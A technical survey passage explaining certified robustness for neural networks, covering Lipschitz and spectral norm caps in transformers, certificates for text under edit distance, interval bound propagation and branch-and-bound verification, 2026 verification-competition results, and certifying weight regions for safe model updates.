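The soft cap replaces each singular value s with r = s − αs³, then replaces r with r + αr³. With α = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but one of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. The method chooses α at each training step so that the reduction cancels the largest increase the last update could have caused.

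That requires knowing how large an update can be. AdamW, a standard optimizer, doesn't limit the spectral norm of its updates. Muon, a newer one, keeps it at or below the learning rate η. This turns ordinary weight decay into a real constraint. If decay shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη and the update then adds at most η, a matrix that starts with norm at most 1/λ ends the step with norm at most

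(1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ

So a decay setting of λ = 0.1 caps the norm at 10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same fact to get a product bound that holds at every training step.

In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and on transformers with 2 million weights, Muon gave both better performance and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Among the classifiers trained with Muon, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within 1% of weight decay's best accuracy. Lower bounds also went with better resistance to attack. Of two classifiers with about 45% accuracy on unaltered images, the one with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619.

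The small transformers learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. One with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline used AdamW and may not have been well tuned.

Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million weights on web text. In the results below, accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly, and an activation is any number the network computes on the way to its output.

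| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| *LipsFormer* design | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

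The last model needed four times as much training text as the others to match the baseline. The caps had a practical benefit, since the same architecture without caps or layer normalization failed to train. Spectral normalization used a quick estimate of each norm and left the weights about 10% above the cap, so a certificate would have to use the final norms.

### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

Newhouse and colleagues first calculate a limit on the size of the token vectors, then use it to bound attention's sensitivity. They measure size by the root mean square of a vector's entries, and every embedding starts with size at most 1.

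Suppose every matrix has norm 16. An attention block multiplies each token by a value matrix and an output matrix, so it could enlarge the token by 16 × 16 = 256. The design divides this by 3, and the averaging step reduces the growth further:

23/24 + 256/(3 × 24) ≈ 4.5

The same calculation for a feedforward block gives about 10.4, so the limit on token size grows by a factor of about 47 in each of the 12 layers. The limit is about 10¹⁸ when tokens enter the twelfth layer.

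If the tokens entering an attention block have size at most A, the block's Lipschitz bound is 16⁴ · A², where the A² appears for the same reason as the R² in the three-token example. After averaging, each attention block multiplies the network's bound by about 2,700 · A². This factor is about 2,700 in the first layer, where A = 1, and about 10⁴⁰ in the twelfth. Multiplying the factors for all 24 blocks gives roughly 10²⁷⁴, which is close on this scale to the published 10²⁶⁴. The A² terms contribute about 220 of the 274 powers of ten. With a cap of 1, A never exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't build up across layers. Most of the bound of 10 then comes from a factor of 8 that the model applies to its final scores.

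For any realistic margin, the large bound is vacuous because no other input that the computer can represent lies within the radius it certifies. That radius is far below 10⁻²⁰⁰, while two different numbers in the usual 32-bit format are at least 10⁻⁴⁵ apart.

Even the bound of 10 limits only the root mean square change across all the output scores, so a single score can change by much more. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a root mean square change of 1 allows one score to change by √50,000, or about 224.

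### Small activations are not a certificate

The largest activations in the table come from one batch of about 393,000 tokens. The calculation allows token vectors of size 10²⁰ at the end of the network, but no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160. Ordinary text evidently doesn't push the network near its worst case. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that activations this small may allow such models to run with less precise arithmetic.

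Measuring activations on a batch certifies nothing, though, because an attacker can choose text unlike anything in the batch. Small activations don't imply low sensitivity either, as the steep but nearly zero function g₁₀₀ showed earlier. Even a proof that no activation exceeds 160 wouldn't be enough for this method, because using 160 as the limit on A still gives a bound of about 10¹⁰⁰.

Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed a transformer in which each block takes a small step that provably doesn't increase differences in the token being processed when the other tokens stay fixed. They proved that such networks can approximate any single-output function that has this property and responds to the other tokens at a limited rate. However, the permitted step size shrinks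 as the inputs get larger, and the limit on the other tokens' influence depends on the network's depth.

Another approach covers only some inputs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention's output when its inputs lie within known limits. *BlockCert* (2025) couldn't prove that every block in real language models is 1-Lipschitz over all inputs, so it assumed Lipschitz bounds and combined them with errors measured on sample text. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

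### What a small bound would buy for text

Even if someone trained a good language model with a small Lipschitz bound, its certificates would cover small changes to the embedding vectors, whereas a user can only change the text, which replaces some tokens with others. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other embedding, the certificate covers no other text.

A larger radius would cover some replacements, but not necessarily harmless ones. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". A patient who asks whether to increase a dose may need the opposite answer from one who asks whether to decrease it. For images, people want stable predictions because a tiny change in the pixels almost never changes the correct label, but no comparable distance is known for text.

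Edit distance at least measures changes that people can make. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a weight constraint to certify small convolutional classifiers against such edits. It uses a version of edit distance that also applies to the sequences of vectors inside the network. Each layer can increase this distance by at most a factor that depends on its weights, and these factors multiply as in the product bound. Dividing each layer by its factor makes the network 1-Lipschitz, so a margin of 2.3 guarantees that two edits can't change the predicted class.

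On a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, one of these classifiers was 74.8% accurate. Its predictions were both correct and certified for 38.8% of articles at one edit and 13.9% at two. Testing every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of its predictions were correct and stable, so much of the gap between 74.8% and 38.8% came from the bound. But that test took 29 seconds per article, while the certificate took 0.01 seconds. The constraint also reduced accuracy. On movie reviews, similar classifiers reached up to 89% without it and at most about 70% with it.

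Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the method doesn't extend to transformers because of tokenization as well as attention. Most language models group characters into tokens before processing them, and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for that step. A single typo can split one familiar token into several unrelated ones.

Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by leaving the weights unrestricted. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers based on the transformer RoBERTa by deleting random tokens from many copies of a text and taking a majority vote. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion and an attacker replaces k tokens. With probability 0.9ᵏ, all the replaced tokens are deleted and the remaining text could also have come from the original. The winning class can therefore lose at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the vote. If it starts with 99%, it keeps its majority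 after any six replacements, since 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.52. The certificates also cover insertions and deletions. *AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of longer texts, which increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods. As with images, each certificate has a small chance of being false.

These guarantees suit tasks such as spam detection, where a few edits to a long email rarely change whether it is spam. They suit short texts less well, because a single edit can reverse the meaning. A sentiment classifier with a one-edit certificate for both "The film was not good" and "The film was good" must be wrong about one of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. A chatbot needs to respond differently to "How do I defuse a bomb?" and "How do I build a bomb?", though they differ by one word.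 An attacker who rewrites the second question from scratch is also soon outside any radius these methods can certify.

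## How do certified training and verification obtain their guarantees?

Certified training and formal verification compute limits on what a particular network can output for a specified set of inputs, such as every image within some distance of a test image. A norm cap instead limits the network's response to every possible change in its input, whatever the developer's specification.

### Passing a box through a network

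Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes lower and upper limits through a network one layer at a time. Take a classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The margin is the correct class's score minus the other's. At the input (6, 4) it is 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. Suppose the specification requires a positive margin whenever neither coordinate changes by more than 1, so x₁ lies between 5 and 7 and x₂ between 3 and 5.

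The sum x₁ + x₂ is 10 at the center of this box and can change by up to 2 in either direction, so it lies between 8 and 12. Likewise, the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 4. ReLU changes none of these limits. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ shows that the margin is at least 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, so the specification holds. In general, a layer turns a box with center c and radius r into one with center Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval.

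The true minimum is 5, because the margin equals 2x₂ − 1 everywhere in this box. IBP misses that x₁ cancels, because it combines h₁ = 8, which occurs only at (5, 3), with h₂ = 4, which occurs only at (7, 3). If each input may move by 3, IBP finds a lower limit of 4 − 8 − 1 = −5, which is too low to prove that the margin stays positive, although the true minimum is 1.

IBP works with actual ranges of values, so it can use information that the product of layer norms ignores. For example, the product bound for ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is a million, but IBP shows that the output is 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

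### From a bound to a training loss

Standard training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^−margin). In the example with radius 3, the loss is 0.0009 at the original input and 0.31 at the worst input in the box. Replacing the margin with IBP's lower bound of −5 gives 5.01, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. IBP training adjusts the weights to reduce this upper bound. With more than two classes, it compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bound on every other class's score.

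The bound is computed from the weights using simple operations, so gradient-based training can optimize it like any other loss. In the example, changing the weight on h₂ from −1 to −¼ raises IBP's lower limit to 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. IBP is as crude as before, but it is now sufficient because the network has changed. The network also makes much less use of h₂, which a harder task might need.

Starting with the full box tends to make training unstable. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced IBP training in 2018, therefore enlarged the box gradually over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

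The guarantee comes from bounding the trained network's outputs, one image at a time. A certified loss can't provide a guarantee by itself because it doesn't exclude any weights. Training may end with a low average loss and still leave many images without a certificate.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear relaxation is a more precise way to bound a network. When each input in the example may move by 3, x₁ − x₂ lies between −4 and 8. Over that range, ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, so

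h₂ ≤ ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 4)

Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of ⅓x₁ + (5/3)x₂ − 11/3, whose minimum is −1, at (3, 1). This is much tighter than −5 because the formula preserves how h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that training on tighter relaxations has consistently given worse results than training on IBP, even though tighter relaxations give bounds closer to the truth. They cite two explanations.

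Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to optimization, since tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. For example, one common relaxation bounds ReLU from below with a line, which is z if z's range extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise. If a tiny weight change shifts the range from [−4, 4.01] to [−4, 3.99], the lower bound at z = −4 jumps from −4 to 0. IBP's bounds change continuously with the weights.

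Mao and colleagues found that training with interval bound propagation (IBP) produces networks on which IBP is more precise, while training with other bounds does not. For example, interval bounds are exact for networks with only nonnegative weights, because every neuron reaches its minimum at the same corner of the input box. Training with a tighter relaxation pushes the weights less strongly toward such networks.

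The advantage of IBP can depend on the size of the perturbation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned CROWN-IBP, which starts with a linear relaxation and moves toward IBP during training. For large perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, the best settings ended almost entirely on IBP, but for small perturbations, keeping some of the tighter linear bound helped.

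### Mixing certified and adversarial losses

Adversarial training searches the box for an input with a high loss and trains on it. Since the search may miss the worst input, it gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while IBP gives an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks resist known attacks well and keep good accuracy on unaltered images, but verifiers can prove very little about them. The leading methods combine adversarial training with IBP.

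MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, minimizes

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box around the input that an attack finds, instead of to the whole box. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, starts with an adversarially trained "teacher" network. A second network learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while minimizing the IBP loss.

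In tests on Tiny-ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied α from 0.05 to 0.0005. As α fell, accuracy rose both on clean images and under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first but then dropped steeply, so a small amount of IBP loss was essential.

None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training, regardless of how the weights were obtained.

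On CIFAR-10, with each color value allowed to change by up to 2/255, the teacher classified 88.7% of clean images correctly and 72.4% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images. The AD-CERT network classified 79.2% of clean images correctly and 68.4% under attack, and the verifier certified 65.1%. Compared with the teacher, it lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy and 4 points of accuracy under attack, but most of its measured robustness was proven rather than inferred from failed attacks.

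The table below gives recent results. The MTL-IBP figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The rest come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz design, and the other networks use ReLU.

| Dataset | Largest change per value | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
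| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
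| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% |

These radii aren't comparable with the Euclidean ones for norm-capped classifiers. A box of radius 2/255 lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by up to that much at once, so its corners are a Euclidean distance of 0.43 from its center.

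At 8/255, the newer methods have gained about half a point of certified accuracy over plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also found that older methods looked weak partly because nobody had tuned them well. With better settings, CROWN-IBP gained almost 6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 over the best published results.

They also criticize the field's habit of choosing training settings by their results on the test images, though they did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images, every method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 did worse on the test set. The individual certificates remain valid, but published percentages are probably too high as estimates for new images.

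### Splitting a hard problem into cases

A network that fails an IBP check may still meet the specification. Given enough time, a complete verifier would either prove that it does or find a counterexample.

The difficulty comes from neurons that may be active or inactive within the box. In the example with radius 3, h₁ is always active because x₁ + x₂ is at least 4, while h₂ can be either. The verifier treats the two possibilities separately:

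- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at least 3.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 1.

The margin is positive in both cases. This completes the proof, which neither IBP nor the linear relaxation could provide on its own. Case splits need a bound that keeps track of the inputs, so the split would not have helped IBP. In the second case, IBP would still let h₂ range up to 8, and the lower limit would still be −5.

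Exact verification is NP-hard, and n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. The networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have only 300 neurons each, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound avoids checking most of these cases. It first computes a linear relaxation of the whole problem and stops if that is enough to prove safety. If not, it splits the problem into the two cases for one undecided neuron, bounds each, discards any it can prove safe and splits the rest again. For networks with few inputs, it can divide the input box instead.

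The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of its linear relaxations to get the best bound. It also uses the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, to tighten the bound for that case, and it processes many cases in parallel on a GPU.

Proofs can still take a long time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change their comparison of methods.

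Certified accuracy therefore depends partly on how long the verifier runs. Ladner and colleagues report two MTL-IBP networks for this setting. The wider one had higher clean accuracy (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the other. If it had been able to prove all of those images safe, the wider network's certified accuracy would have been 2 points higher than the other's.

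### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which organizers run all verifiers on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and an incorrect answer lost 150.

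The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six benchmarks show where the other 209 came from:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
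| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every VGGNet16 instance, though some let only a single pixel change. It failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, even though these have only two or three layers and their designers replaced layer normalization to make verification easier. On a benchmark of networks from certified training, deliberately weighted toward hard images, it solved 38 of 60 instances.

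The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on a typical network, because the benchmark designers selected the instances. Several removed images that a simple method could already certify. Others chose very small sets of inputs, such as the views from a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimeter.

The safeNLP benchmark tests classifiers that recognize medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with a similar meaning, converted them into vectors of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained them all. The classifiers violated 61% of the specifications. But the boxes also contain vectors that may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type.

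The organizers counted incorrect answers from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they don't show how many safety proofs were false, which is the error that matters most to someone relying on a certificate.

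Some false proofs may also have escaped notice. The organizers can refute a proof only with a valid counterexample, and the transformer benchmark left out most images for which an attack had succeeded. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received full marks on that benchmark, but ten of its answers on others were counted as incorrect, and the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check.

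Rounding also led to conflicting results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the exact property while another correctly refuted a slightly different one. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the specification exactly to overturn another tool's proof.

α,β-CROWN also won the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but only seven tools took part in the final ranking and there were 16 regular benchmarks. Because the benchmarks changed, the totals for the two years don't measure progress on the same problems. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances with no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool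 Claude Code.

The 2026 competition also introduced a specification language that can compare several runs of a network. One new benchmark tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 instances.

### A guarantee for the whole input space

Most of these certificates cover a small region around one input. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2026) enforces properties that compare any two inputs in the permitted range, such as monotonicity, global robustness and individual fairness. Individual fairness requires nearly equal outputs for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race.

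Checking a large network's input-output behavior directly would be too hard, so SMiLE changes the architecture. A large "backbone" network computes numbers from the input. Two much simpler auxiliary models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and the network clips any number that falls outside its limits. A linear layer then produces the output.

Suppose the backbone computes a single number, and the network outputs that number clipped to between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.4. If two inputs differ by at most 0.2, their outputs differ by at most 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5, whatever the backbone computes.

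During training, an optimization program looks for pairs of inputs at which the auxiliary models would allow a violation, and each pair it finds adds a penalty to the loss. After training, the method keeps adjusting the auxiliary models and the linear layer until the program proves that no such pair exists. If the program can't prove this, the method still gives an upper limit on the violation. Francobaldi and colleagues obtained a complete proof for every network they report for monotonicity, robustness and fairness.

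The proof doesn't depend on the backbone, so it holds for every setting of the backbone's weights. In the containment test, S can include all of these settings, as long as the auxiliary models and the linear layer stay fixed.

The usefulness test is harder to pass. The proof must cover the case where the backbone is at its upper limit for x and its lower limit for x′, even when x and x′ are the same input. So moving the backbone from one limit to the other can never change the output by more than the property allows. For monotonicity the permitted decrease is zero, so the backbone can have no influence on the output and the auxiliary models have to do the whole task.

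Francobaldi and colleagues tested SMiLE's robustness on a network that decides whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The network classified 95.9% of clean images correctly and was certified on 90.6% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, while a CROWN-IBP network reached 99.6% and 99.0%. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answered "no" would be correct and certifiable on roughly 90%. SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, while CROWN-IBP took 11.2 seconds. SMiLE performed better on fairness, where it was more accurate than a competing method at similar or lower levels of measured unfairness.

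### What a certificate covers

An ordinary certificate applies to one θ, one specification and one stated set of inputs, so a certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 proves nothing about images outside the test set. It can also estimate certified accuracy on new images from the same source, but only if the developer did not use the test images to choose the training settings. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about one percentage point.

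A user can get a certificate for a new image by running the verifier on it. IBP takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, while branch and bound may take minutes and still not produce a certificate.

Changing the weights voids the certificate, even if the new network performs just as well on ordinary tests. In the two-input example with radius 3, changing the weight on h₂ from −1 to −1.3 lowers the margin at (6, 4) only from 7 to 6.4. But at (9, 1), which is still in the box, the margin falls from 1 to −1.4, so the classifier misclassifies that point. Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding the weights to save memory all change θ, so after each of them the developer has to rerun the verifier on every image that needs a certificate.

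## Can a whole region of weights be certified before an update?

Rerunning a verifier after every update is slow, and the developer may no longer have the data that the specification refers to. The developer can instead certify a whole region of weights once and keep every later update inside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed a general method for this. One intended use is medical software, because US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to a model only if the manufacturer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

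### Projecting an update into a safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set of weight vectors that contains the current weights, and every network in it must keep some expected score, such as the error rate on the original task, at or below a limit δ. The region therefore passes the containment test by construction. Training can then use any algorithm and any data, including data an attacker chose. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the developer projects them back by replacing them with the nearest point inside. For a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each weight, this only requires clipping each weight to its limits.

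The two-weight network f(x) = v · ReLU(wx) starts at (w, v) = (1, 1) and must satisfy f(1) ≥ 0.5. If both weights stay between 0.71 and 1.29, the lowest possible value of f(1) is 0.71² ≈ 0.504, so every network in this box meets the specification. If training on a new task would move the weights to (0.5, 1.6), clipping each one to the allowed range gives (0.71, 1.29), where f(1) ≈ 0.92.

The proposed weights were also safe, with f(1) = 0.8, but they lay outside the box. A second box, with w ≥ 0.5 and v ≥ 1, is also safe and contains them. The starting point (1, 1) also belongs to a third safe box, with w ≥ 1 and v ≥ 0.5. No safe box can contain both the second and third boxes, because it would also have to contain (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25, so the choice of box determines what the network can still learn.

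### Interval bounds with uncertain weights

For a larger network, the proof uses interval bound propagation (IBP) with the roles of weights and inputs reversed. The input is a fixed example, and each weight has a lower and an upper limit.

Suppose a chain of ten layers has one neuron per layer, no biases, and every weight between 0.9 and 1.1. For an input of 1, the output lies between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. It reaches the lower limit when all ten weights are 0.9 and the upper limit when they are all 1.1.

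Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues represent each interval by its center and radius, which makes computation on large matrices fast but slightly less precise. The product of [0.9, 1.1] with itself is [0.81, 1.21], but their formula gives [0.79, 1.21]. In the ten-layer chain, with ReLU after every layer but the last, these losses accumulate and reduce the lower limit from 0.35 to −0.24. The bound is still sound, but it no longer proves that the output is positive.

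Interval bounds also don't account for cancellation between weights, just as they didn't for inputs in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If w is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x = 1, ReLU(wx) − ReLU(wx) is always 0, but IBP gives a range of [−0.2, 0.2]. That range would be exact if the two neurons had separate weights, because one could then be 0.9 and the other 1.1.

A similar problem makes early layers almost impossible to change. Suppose that every layer has 100 neurons and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If each input to a layer is uncertain by 0.001, IBP adds up the absolute effects and makes each output uncertain by 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01. After two more layers the uncertainty is 1. Most of these errors would normally cancel, because the weights have both signs, but IBP's bounds must cover the case where none do. Uncertainty in the last layer's weights doesn't grow like this, because it doesn't pass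 through any further layers. The certified box therefore has to be very narrow for early layers to keep the final limits tight, but it can be much wider for late ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of deep networks can become effectively frozen.

### Enlarging the box and checking it

The method looks for a large box by trying to maximize

size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case error)

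where IBP supplies the worst-case error and λ is never negative. This is a primal-dual method, which alternates between adjusting the box to increase the expression and adjusting λ. While the worst-case error is above δ, λ rises, which puts more pressure on the box to shrink. While the error is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it gives the optimizer no direction. The method instead uses the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The optimizer may also stop at a box that slightly exceeds the limit. A final check therefore runs IBP on the finished box to compute a lower bound on its real accuracy, and the guarantee depends on this check, as in certified training.

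In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. Later steps mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the important weights stayed nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes as the box grows and certify each one. During the next task, they project the proposed weights into whichever box is closest or gives the lowest loss.

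The final check covers only a finite set of examples, whereas the specification concerns the expected score on all data from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the necessary correction. For accuracy measured on N examples, it is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is false. Suppose IBP proves that every network in a box is right on at least 90% of 1,000 examples. For β = 0.01, the correction is 4.8 percentage points, so the guaranteed accuracy on new data is 85.2%. With only 100 examples it would be 74.8%. A single correction covers every network in the box because IBP already assumes the worst weights for each example. But the examples must not have influenced the choice of box, or the optimizer could have fitted the box to them.

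### What the certificates guarantee in practice

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method of this kind, InterContiNet, for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. After training the network on a task, the method starts with a large box around the resulting weights and shrinks it until IBP certifies enough of the training examples. The weights and box for the next task must lie inside the previous box. The method enforces this exactly by writing each new weight as the old weight plus a limited fraction of the old interval's radius.

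The guaranteed accuracy can be far below the accuracy a network keeps in ordinary training. In one experiment, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. A threshold of 95% guarantees that later training can't reduce this below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%. A threshold of 5% lowers the guaranteed minimum to below 5%, but the observed accuracy still stayed above 90% while the network learned the remaining tasks. The guarantees also cover only the training examples, with no correction for new data.

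On Split-MNIST, a network learns the ten digits in five successive pairs. When tested without being told which pair a digit came from, InterContiNet averaged 40.7% accuracy across the five pairs, compared with 18.9% for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to important weights. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs and guarantees nothing, reached 49.4%. On an easier version of CIFAR-10, in which all tasks share the same two answers, InterContiNet did about as well as ordinary training with no protection against forgetting (69.5% against 69.2%).

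Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticize InterContiNet for accepting any box that passes instead of looking for a large one. They also found that its boxes tended to collapse. On two Split-MNIST tasks, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to compute the box and their own method took 13. Their whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for training without protection.

In the Split-MNIST experiments, all layers could change, but the network had only two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. The method was competitive with EWC and Learning without Forgetting when the network classified digits without being given their pair. But the box could be very restrictive for learning a second pair. Accuracy on the new pair averaged only 20% when the box was chosen only to be large. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the old task raised this to 39%. When some data from the new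 task was available in advance, the method could instead use it to leave room for changes to the weights that mattered for that task, which raised accuracy to 73%. This works for planned updates, but a developer responding to an unexpected problem wouldn't have that data in advance.

For Split-CIFAR, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the first task and then updated only its final linear layer. (Their appendix describes the trainable part as a small multilayer network on top of ResNet18, but the convolutional layers stay fixed in both descriptions.) When the network only had to tell animals from vehicles, their method's observed accuracy was consistently higher than that of the unprotected and penalty-based methods. Its certified accuracy was lower than the observed accuracy of those methods, which had no guarantee.

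The experiments with language models also changed only a linear layer. Five models turned each text into a vector, which a linear classifier used to decide whether the text was hateful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a box of weights that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and then trained the classifier on five other datasets while keeping its weights inside the box. This constraint sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset, but some of the constrained classifiers matched or beat one trained with EWC. The certified accuracy on Jigsaw was lower than the observed accuracy but still informative. A similar experiment, which extended an English sentiment classifier to other languages, also produced useful guarantees.

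For a single linear layer, IBP gives exact limits for each example because the input vector is fixed and each weight appears only once. The certified accuracy can still be lower than the true worst case, because the worst weights for one example may be harmless for another. Suppose a classifier has one adjustable bias b between −1 and 1. It gets one example right if 0.5 + b is positive and another if −0.5 + b is negative. The first is wrong only when b ≤ −0.5 and the second only when b ≥ 0.5, so at least one is always right and the accuracy never falls below 50%. Checking the examples separately certifies neither, which gives a certified accuracy of 0%.

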